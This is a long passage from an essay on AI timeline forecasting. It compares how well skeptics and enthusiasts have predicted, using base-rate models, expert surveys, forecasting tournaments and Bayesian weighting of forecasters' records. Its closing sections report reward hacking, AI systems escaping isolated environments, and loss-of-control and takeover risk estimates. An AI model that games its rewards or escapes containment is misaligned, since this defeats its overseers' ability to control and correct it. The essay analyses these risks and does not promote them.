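There is better evidence that the predictions were uninformative. The newer ones that Armstrong and Sotala collected looked much like the failed ones, as we would expect if people say "twenty years" regardless of the facts. More recent forecasts seem more responsive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that dates had moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Forecasters may be responding to real progress or to shared excitement, but neither is a reason to expect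 AI later than one did before.

A defender of the discount might cite a base rate. If one in ten comparable promises came true on time, the next comparable one should get about a 10% chance. But if promises carry no information, that 10% is just how often projects of that kind succeed on time, so the forecaster still has to decide what kind of project the new one is.

### Fifty years of failure as a number

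The failures themselves are evidence, even if the promises aren't. If many people try to do something for fifty years and don't succeed, it probably isn't easy. The French mathematician Laplace proposed a rule that turns such a record into a probability. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and it starts by considering every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n failures and no successes:

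chance of success next year = 1 / (n + 2)

The 2 is there because the starting assumption has the same effect as having already seen one success and one failure. In 2006, fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop, the rule gave human-level AI a chance of 1/52 in the following year. To get the chance for the next twenty years, multiply the chances of failing in each one. Nearly everything cancels:

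51/52 × 52/53 × … × 70/71 = 51/71

The chance of at least one success was 20/71, or about 28%. Kassan wrote his article that year. If he had applied this rule and considered only AI's half century of failure, he would have given it that chance of succeeding by 2026.

However, the rule sets the odds of success too high. In a report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) points out that it gives AI's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, which is implausible for an ambitious research project. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

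Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures:

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1, the chance of success at some point in the next m years is:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 20/71 again. Davidson's own central choice for N is 300, which gives 20/369, or about 5%.

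He chose that number by looking at several kinds of past cases. One was ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and then lowered his estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. Another was inventions that transformed work and society, which are very rare. He considers all these arguments weak and thinks anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is reasonable.

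The choice of starting chance matters far more than the fifty years of failure, as the same formula shows:

| Chance in the first year | Success within the first 20 years | Success within 20 years, after 50 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 95% | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Half a century of failure should greatly lower the estimate of anyone who thought AI would be easy, but someone who always thought it would be hard expected that failure, so it lowers their estimate by less than a percentage point. A skeptic who ends up near zero must therefore have started near zero. Davidson similarly argues that, for the period up to 2036, the failure so far is "not strong evidence" for a low probability, and that anyone well below 5% must have expected from the outset that AI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

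Neither version of the formula could produce "never", because both assume that each year has some chance of success. With the 1-in-300 start, the median forecast as of 2006 puts human-level AI 349 years away, so Shermer's "centuries" was a defensible best guess by this method. But the same calculation gives a 10% chance within 39 years, which he left out.

Davidson also allows for the possibility that AI is impossible, giving it an initial 10% probability in his central case. Fifty years of failure should raise this a little, to 11.5%, if the alternative is the 1-in-300 model. If the alternative is Laplace's rule, it rises to 85%, because fifty years of failure would be very unlikely if AI were easy. This may be why the founders' broken promises persuaded people so strongly that AI was impossible. Someone who considers only two possibilities, that AI is as easy as Simon said or that it can't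 be done, will conclude that it can't be done. They make the mistake of leaving out the possibility that AI is hard but achievable.

Davidson also measures trials by researchers' work and by computing power instead of by years. He expected companies to increase the computing power behind their largest systems very quickly, so counting each increase as a trial puts an unusually large number of trials before 2036. His central estimate for human-level AI by 2036 is 4% counting years, 8% counting researchers' work and 15% counting computing power. Combining them gives about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

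These are only starting points, because Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do, which he admits some people consider the most important evidence. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, called the model useless because there was never a clear "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. Nobody can say what chance AI had in 1956, but this is equally a problem for skeptics, because without a starting number the record of failure doesn't yield any probability, low or high.

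### Hanson's extrapolation

Robin Hanson tried to get a base rate from AI's progress instead of its failures. In 2012 Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, asked people who had spent twenty years in a part of AI how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. He and the colleagues he asked at a conference put it at about 5% to 10%, with no sign of acceleration. If progress continues at the same speed:

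years left = 20 / (share covered) − 20

If 20 years of research had covered 10% of the distance to human-level AI, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace, or 380 years if research had covered only 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century and might be many centuries away.

The method asks experts about something they have watched happen, which they should know more about than the future. Hanson also told people to think of their field as it was twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't pick out only the parts that had since done well. He kept asking until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. The last column below applies his formula to five of them.

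| Person | Part of AI | Asked in | Share covered in 20 years | Human level expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie | Processing language | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Aaron Dollar | Grasping objects with robot hands | 2014 | Under 1% | After 3990 |
| Boi Faltings | Satisfying many constraints at once, as in timetabling | 2013 | Already past human level | Before 1993 |

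Cardie's answer has had the clearest test. She was the most optimistic of the people who thought their field still had some way to go, but her figure put human-level language processing in 2093. Programs now translate, summarize and answer questions about as well as most people do, roughly seventy years before that date. Mitchell's figure looks even worse, since a language model in one informal trial a few years ago solved nine out of ten letter puzzles of the kind she had used to study analogy.

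The extrapolation failed for language mainly because it assumed a constant speed. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Asya Bergal applied the same formula to Hanson's answers and to a similar question in Grace's 2016 survey. Hanson's answers gave a median of 372 years from 2020, and the 2016 answers gave 36 years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their field was speeding up.

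Part of the gap comes from differences in who answered each survey. Hanson sought only veterans. In the 2016 survey, the eight people with at least twenty years in their field gave answers implying 142 years, while those with less than ten years implied 24. Veterans were averaging over two decades of mostly slow progress, while newcomers had seen only the fast years since deep learning took off. The veterans' experience, normally a reason to trust their judgment, led them to give more weight to a period that had ended.

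After GPT-3 appeared, Hanson's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* gave a median date of 2150 for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it wouldn't happen within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. His forecast for human-level AI as a whole hasn't been tested yet. Robot hands remain much clumsier than human ones, and he can reasonably say that human-level AI needs most human abilities, not just language.

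His reasons had become more personal. In 1983 some impressive AI demonstrations persuaded him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley. He spent nine years there in AI research and found that he had been quite wrong. He wrote that such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain".

If so, that undermines Hanson's own survey, which asked people to judge this kind of distance. People who can't tell how far away human-level AI is could be wrong in either direction, so his lesson from 1983 supports a wide range of dates better than it supports a late date. He also pointed out that the economy pays AI very little compared with human workers, but pay measures deployment, which can lag far behind capability.

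### Which past cases count

Hanson and Davidson both took a base rate from the past, but they got very different answers because they chose different past cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that a single event belongs to many reference classes and that each can give it a different probability. The paper argues that this isn't really a problem, and relates it to the idea that the right categories depend on one's goal. That idea fits AI fairly well, since a city planning for driverless cars and a student choosing a research topic need different base rates.

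Base rates work very well in some fields. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) advises planners to collect the costs of similar finished projects and see where the new one is likely to fall among them. This is usually more accurate than an estimate based on the details of the plan. But the paper warns that the method can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent, and says finding good data on comparable projects is the hardest part. Human-level AI has no precedent, and a forecaster in 2006 had no earlier case of a program that could write essays and computer code.

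Skeptics usually chose AI's past promises, which look like a long list of failures, as their reference class. But Muehlhauser found that the promises of human-level AI came mostly from one short period, and most of the people who made them were relying on hand-written rules. Those promises failed for much the same reason, so they are far weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be.

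Kurzweil and Legg used the growth of computing power as their reference class, which had been fairly regular for decades. That growth couldn't show that more computing would produce intelligence, which was a large assumption in 1999, but it did suggest, correctly, that conditions would soon be very different from those in which earlier attempts had failed. Davidson's figures show how much the choice of reference class matters. If he counts calendar years from 1956, his central estimate for 2036 is 4%. If he counts computing power from 2000, when about as much as the brain uses first became affordable, and chooses a high starting chance, it is 28%.

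Third, enthusiasts like to cite the skeptics who turned out to be wrong about chess, translation or common sense. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against relying on such cases. Neural network researchers heard for decades that their method had limits, and then proved the doubters wrong. So when somebody tells them that no program can accurately predict crime or job performance, they tend to assume the person is another uninformed outsider.

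Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles have changed. In the 1980s neural networks lacked data and computing power, and getting more of both solved the problem. Many of the obstacles to using AI in the world are partly social. For example, one team working on car loans struggled to decide what its program should predict. Products also meet many unusual cases that no test included, and in medicine or driving a single failure can be catastrophic. Being right about neural networks therefore gave researchers no reason to be confident that these obstacles would be overcome.

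This is right, and the slow spread of driverless taxis supports it. But the same reasoning counts against discounting new claims because of past hype. Neither past successes nor past failures show whether researchers will overcome the next obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor were also much less careful about capability. They described deep learning as working well in "a limited set of domains and tasks", and dismissed talk of human-level AI without arguing against it. The set of tasks has since grown enormously.

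A better way to choose among reference classes is to ask why the old cases failed and whether that reason still applies. Simon's and Lenat's projects depended on people writing down what they knew, which was no longer necessary once programs could learn from examples. Expert systems spread slowly because they needed a lot of paid staff, and so do driverless taxis. Obstacles to capability were often specific to one method and disappeared with it, while obstacles to deployment remained because they come mostly from customers, laws and the physical world. This difference explains most of the pattern in the eight cases.

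Marcus made the opposite choice in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, a post about predictions that AI would soon do Nobel-quality science. He argued that such science is much harder than driving, which AI had not reliably solved. It is certainly harder for people, but the difficulties are different for a program. A driving program has to handle rare events on real roads, where mistakes kill, while a program looking for a proof can fail many times without hurting anyone and have a computer check the attempt that works. In November 2026, when people still did nearly all the driving, a mathematician guiding Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

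Some writers choose a much broader class. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) groups AI with every other technology that people expected to destroy civilization, though it accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. Members of a broader class have less in common, so a single explanation is less likely to cover all their failures.

### Whose forecasts people remember

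All these reference classes consist of forecasts that somebody wrote down and somebody else remembered. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) shows how this can distort the record. It recommends an overview of predictions since the 1950s that includes the 1970 *Life* quotation that Minsky denied and Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029, which can't have failed yet.

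Extravagant claims survive because they are fun to repeat, while cautious ones often go unrecorded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that someone who expects AI after 2050 may not bother to say so, and so isn't counted as having made a prediction. The people who do make predictions are also an unusual group, because people are more likely to join a field if they expect it to succeed. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* infers that the recorded predictions are too early by "roughly decades", based on the large gap between the predictions of AI researchers and those of people working specifically on human-level AI.

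AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates the size of each effect. Relying on voluntary public statements instead of surveys makes the median date less than a decade too early, and relying on especially optimistic groups makes it about two decades too early. These are guesses, but they justify moving a forecast later by a limited number of years when the forecaster volunteered a date or belongs to an optimistic group. Skeptics seldom made this kind of adjustment. It would have been reasonable for Kurzweil's forecasts, but it gave no reason to turn his decades into centuries. There was much less reason to adjust the answers to Grace's survey, which went to researchers whether or not they had anything to announce.

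The same filter applies to skeptics. People still read Dreyfus and have forgotten Taube, so early criticism of AI looks wiser than it was. The filter also exaggerates the skill of successful optimists. Twenty of the people Kruel interviewed gave dates for human-level AI, and their answers were spread over many decades, so one of them was likely to be close to the true date, whatever it was. Legg had published his forecast before the interview and kept it for years, which makes him more impressive than a lucky guesser, but nobody would be discussing his dates if AI had stalled in 2013.

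### One success, not eight

Luck matters more here than the table of eight cases suggests, because Kassan, Shermer, Marcus, Hofstadter, Mitchell and Brooks all underestimated the same thing, how far deep learning would progress. If it had stopped improving soon after it learned to label photographs, all six would look much wiser, and Legg and Kurzweil would look foolish.

Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence a set of related results contains. If n results have an average correlation of r with each other, they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

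n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nobody can measure r, the correlation between these forecasts. If it is 0.5, the eight cases provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and if it is 0.8, about as much as 1.2. The cases in which the discount helped are also related, since driverless cars, household robots and radiology software met several of the same obstacles. So the eight cases can't show that the hype discount fails in general, and the next technology with a long record of unmet promises may fall short again.

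We can still learn a lot from a single event about forecasters who were certain. Suppose that in 2006 three people put the chance that a program would converse and write about as well as most people by 2026 at 50%, 5% and 0.1%. When it happened, the first person had given the outcome ten times as much probability as the second and 500 times as much as the third. The person who said 5% may have reasoned well and been unlucky, since one in twenty such events should happen. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for the 0.1% forecast, and Kassan made that kind of forecast by calling the chance of finishing a program as complicated as a brain "effectively zero".

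Bad luck is also a weaker excuse for later skeptics. When Kassan wrote in 2006, hardly anyone could have known that neural networks were about to succeed. Skeptics writing after 2012 could see that the method had started to work, and by 2022 they could also see GPT-3. Mitchell in 2018 and Marcus in 2022 were much better placed than Kassan to notice that past failures were no longer a good guide to the current technology.

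## How much weight today's skeptical and alarmed forecasts deserve

Forecasters in 2026 have far more evidence of what deep learning can do than Mitchell had in 2018. They still disagree by decades about when AI will match people, and their estimates of how likely it is to destroy humanity differ by a factor of more than a hundred. But many have made short-range forecasts since 2022, often with probabilities, and enough of these can now be checked to compare the forecasters' records.

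### The forecasts as of December 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range forecasts). In April and May 2026 it asked them about AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

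People who quote only the date 2050 leave out the other 20%. The experts also gave a 25% chance, on the same condition, that it would happen by 2039, so their overall forecast is roughly:

By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

Others expect powerful AI much sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from late November, Patel (2026) asked two researchers about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research to produce still better AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a more than 50% chance that this would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about 20%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep improving for long by writing better software if computing power and data stayed fixed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

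Patel, the podcast's host, had changed his own mind a few weeks earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away earlier in the year, but now expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He was persuaded by AI's progress in mathematics. Models could barely solve high school competition problems in 2024, but in the fall of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics. Critics reply that AI is good at settling questions people already posed but has shown little ability to pose new ones. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new training recipe works.

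In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives the AI Futures Project's view, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticized overconfident deep learning researchers, hold one of the leading skeptical positions. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread through the economy over decades, because organizations and institutions change slowly. Their forecast is largely about how AI will be deployed, so much of it could be right even if Patel is right about what AI will be able to do.

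| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work: 80% by 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same, with a median of 2047 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Decades for AI's effects to spread |
| Erdil | November 2026 | About 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029; full automation around 2040 |
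| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Over 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody slows down |

The dates are for different achievements. Beating the best human AI researchers is narrower than doing every office job cheaply. The panel also answered before the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind.

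### How forecasts made since 2022 have turned out

In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts predicted AI progress, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate technology. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

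| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. On climate technology, however, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

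On average, members of neither group did better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Even so, a good record does not necessarily mean that a forecaster knows more than could be learned by extending the current trend.

The 2026 panel may have the same bias as the 2022 one. It predicted the length of the software tasks that the best AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organization METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

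People who expected AI to advance quickly did better on such tests. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began collecting forecasts for 2025, mostly from readers of its newsletter and followers on X. Of the 421 respondents, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with the results.

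| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
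| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents predicted two of the five test scores almost exactly, but put the companies' revenue at only about half its true level. They had been given an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, as the bolder respondents might have done, gives only $19.2 billion. So although enthusiasts expected too much deployment of driverless cars, that pattern does not always hold for software, which needs no fleet.

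The survey is less helpful for choosing between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. As Epoch AI points out, Erdil's dates are late mainly because he thinks test scores are a poor measure of how close AI is to replacing people. Someone who holds that view can predict the scores as well as anyone.

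### Zitron, Aschenbrenner and AI 2027

Ed Zitron, a writer and publicist, is probably the most confident skeptic whose record someone has graded. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* found that he had generally been wrong and had bad reasons for his predictions. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% the next year, to $201 billion. When Google forecast that its Gemini model would have 500 million users by the end of 2025, Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million.

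Luu compiled the list by having ChatGPT suggest predictions and then reading the original posts, whereas Goldblatt's grading of Marcus relied much more heavily on language models. Luu left out predictions that nobody could test and those that were almost certain to come true, such as one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. The list is not a random sample, and Luu expects his article to contain errors. But the misses he describes in detail are large, and they concern revenue and users, where Zitron's supporters think Zitron is strongest. Luu compares Zitron to Kurzweil because both men replaced failed predictions with similar ones due later. Zitron could still be right that some AI company will collapse, but as Luu says, people would go on using the models.

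The alarmed side has detailed forecasts too. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, someone graded eight of its predictions and judged three to be on track: models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, steady growth in effective computing power, and enormous growth in investment. The grader judged two others still open, human-level AI by 2027 and an American government project to build it by 2027 or 2028, and two more, about an intelligence explosion and its consequences, not yet due.

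The grader marked one of Aschenbrenner's eight predictions wrong. He had expected freely downloadable models to fade while American companies kept a lasting lead by guarding their secrets. By mid-2026, Chinese downloadable models were only three to six months behind the best American ones. A reader objected that this was not a clear miss, because the very best models were still secret. The prediction deserves more weight than one in eight, though, because much of the essay's national security advice depended on secrecy working. Like Kurzweil and Legg, Aschenbrenner did best when he extended a trend in computing.

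Kokotajlo and several colleagues made a more precise forecast in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that ends in superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they revised this to about 75%. Grading their own forecast could have biased them in its favor, but they still reported that it had predicted faster progress than occurred.

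A forecast that runs too fast by that much needs a modest correction. Dividing by 0.75 or 0.65 turns a wait of 12 months into one of 16 to 18 months, which would move a superhuman AI researcher expected in late 2027 into the first half of 2028. But by November the project's forecasters thought AI might be speeding up progress sooner than they had predicted. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI, which put the speed-up from AI about five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Such a large change in three months may be a sensible response to new evidence, but it also shows how much the group's dates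 depend on a few measurements that are hard to make.

### Turning a record into a weight

A reader choosing between two forecasters can use Bayes' rule to decide how much weight to give each. The reader starts with equal weights and, for each question, multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened.

Suppose a skeptic and an enthusiast both forecast whether five things will happen, three about what AI will be able to do and two about how widely people will use it. The first three happen and the other two don't.

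| Question | Outcome | Skeptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 1 | Happened | 5% | 60% |
| Capability 2 | Happened | 10% | 50% |
| Capability 3 | Happened | 20% | 70% |
| Deployment 1 | Did not happen | 10% | 90% |
| Deployment 2 | Did not happen | 10% | 80% |

Someone who gives an event 10% gives 90% to its not happening, so the products are:

Skeptic: 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.00081

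Enthusiast: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0042

The skeptic's share of the total is 0.00081 / 0.00501, or about 16%, and the enthusiast's is about 84%.

These weights are too extreme, because the multiplication treats the five questions as separate tests, when they are probably related, as the eight sets of forecasts are. Language models that improve faster than expected will probably do so at mathematics, programming and reading all at once. In the extreme case, the three capability questions amount to a single test and the two deployment questions to another. The three together favor the enthusiast by 210 to 1, and the two together favor the skeptic by 40.5 to 1. To count each group as one question of average difficulty, take the cube root of the first number and the square root of the second:

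Capability: ∛210 ≈ 5.9 to 1 for the enthusiast

Deployment: √40.5 ≈ 6.4 to 1 for the skeptic

Now the skeptic has 52% of the weight and the enthusiast 48%. The enthusiast was ahead in the first calculation mostly because there were three questions of one kind and only two of the other.

A single weight also hides the most useful fact about these two people, which is that the enthusiast is better at questions about capability and the skeptic at questions about deployment. Suppose the skeptic gives a new claim a 10% chance and the enthusiast gives it 70%. If the claim is about capability, the enthusiast should get about 86% of the weight, and the weighted average is 61%. If it is about deployment, the skeptic should get about 86%, and the average falls to 18%.

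The 2022 tournament shows how large the first problem can be. Multiplying the odds from the four AI questions favors the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. Counting the four questions as a single test reduces those odds to 2.8 to 1, which gives the experts 74% of the weight on AI benchmarks. That is still an advantage, but it isn't evidence that they are better at forecasting unrelated subjects, such as the price of hydrogen. Forecasters can also learn from a bad result. In 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did.

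The method needs probabilities, so it is hard to apply to someone like Zitron. Luu thinks some of Zitron's language implies confidence of 99.9999% or more. Taken literally, one miss would reduce his weight by a factor of 500,000 relative to someone who had said 50%. If he meant 90%, the factor would be five. His weight therefore depends almost entirely on how a reader translates his rhetoric into probabilities, though on either reading he loses a lot of it after several such misses.

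For software in the next year or two, people who extend current trends have earned most of the weight, including the AI Futures Project if its dates are moved somewhat later. For robots, vehicles and the reorganization of whole professions, Erdil's caution and the view of AI as a normal technology deserve more weight. Patel (2026) seems to combine the two positions, saying in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities, that this limits their usefulness at work, and that people who think GPT-6 could already automate all office jobs are "totally wrong".

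### Predictions of danger that have been tested

Some alarmed forecasters predicted how AI systems would misbehave, and several of these predictions have now been tested. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and two colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a system might find ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They imagined a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it has become a familiar problem.

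In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many other computer scientists dismissed the idea that AI would take over without warning. They said there would first be signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and that people should panic then. He now thinks the signs have appeared, since AI can escape its isolated environments, and he is impatient with people who respond by naming a new sign. His complaint is fair against anyone who named the old ones. But the skeptics were also partly right, because they had said that warnings would come first, while Yudkowsky had imagined an AI improving itself in a basement with little notice.

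The AI Digest survey supplies a few predictions of danger with probabilities. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cyberattacks, 65% for the same rise in models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three happened, for a Brier score of:

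(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

This is about what they would have scored by saying 50% each time. Even this unusually worried group underestimated how soon a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training make such a weapon. But the ratings are about what models could do, and don't show that anyone has used one to cause a disaster.

### Loss of control

Nobody has yet tested the central prediction, that people will permanently lose control of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more worried than either group about the near future. In *Paul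 Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that superintelligence had about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down, and that the risk of AI taking over in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%.

Skeptics can argue that the successful predictions don't support forecasts of catastrophe. A program that games its test is exploiting a badly written test, and programmers have always had to deal with such faults, which they usually fix before much harm is done. Loss of control would require several further things, including the AI having goals incompatible with human survival, hiding them well enough, and defeating human efforts to stop it. The 2022 tournament also supports the skeptics. Participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about catastrophe than the others, so a good record on benchmarks is not a sign of good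 judgment about extinction.

Alarmed forecasters can reply that they predict catastrophe for the same reason they predicted reward hacking, which is that training rewards whatever developers can measure, and that is never quite what they want. If this is true of a cleaning robot, it may also be true of a system much cleverer than the people grading it, who might not find the fault in time. Christiano accepts that better tests will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single method now available has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The skeptics' argument from the tournament also counts against them, because if accuracy on benchmarks is unrelated to views about catastrophe, the superforecasters' good records don't support the 0.12% estimate either.

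How much the tested predictions should count depends on what the skeptic had expected. Suppose a skeptic gives a 5% chance to the theory that advanced AI will escape human control, and that this theory made widespread reward hacking 95% likely. (These numbers are invented.)

| Chance of reward hacking if AI stays controllable, according to the skeptic | The skeptic's 5% becomes |
|---|---|
| 70% | 7% |
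| 10% | 33% |

Skeptics who always expected this sort of fault have learned very little from it, but those who said that AI would simply do as it was told, or that agents breaking out was science fiction, should be much more worried than before. It is therefore too strong to say that skeptics have learned nothing, though this is close to true for many well-informed ones. There is also evidence for worrying less, since current models mostly behave well in ordinary use. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how much we can infer from that about far more powerful models.

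The skeptics' low figure also depends very little on doubts about AI's progress. In 2026 the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AI that outperforms most professionals before 2100. The people who said 0.12% were a different group at an earlier date, but someone who held both views would be giving the following chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives:

0.0012 / 0.80 = 0.15%

This person is more than 99.8% sure that there won't be a disaster even if AI of that kind exists. No forecasting record could justify that much confidence about a situation that has never occurred, and the same is true for people who are nearly certain of doom.

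A reader with no strong view might average the two groups' forecasts. Equal weights give a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and giving the skeptics nine times as much weight still gives about 2%. To get below 1%, the reader would have to give the skeptics roughly 96% of the weight. Averaging is flawed because anyone can raise the result by naming a large enough number, and the institute chose the concerned group because they were concerned. But even a reader who thinks the alarmed forecasters' figures are far too high can have reason to take the danger seriously.

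Some of the disagreements about capability will be easier to settle. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and to control robots that do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. Brooks expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" until 2035, so he presumably disagrees with the forecast about robots. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The most alarming short-range forecasts may never be scored, because Christiano and the AI Futures Project both assume that nobody slows down. If companies do slow down, perhaps because of such warnings, we won't be able to tell whether the dates were right.
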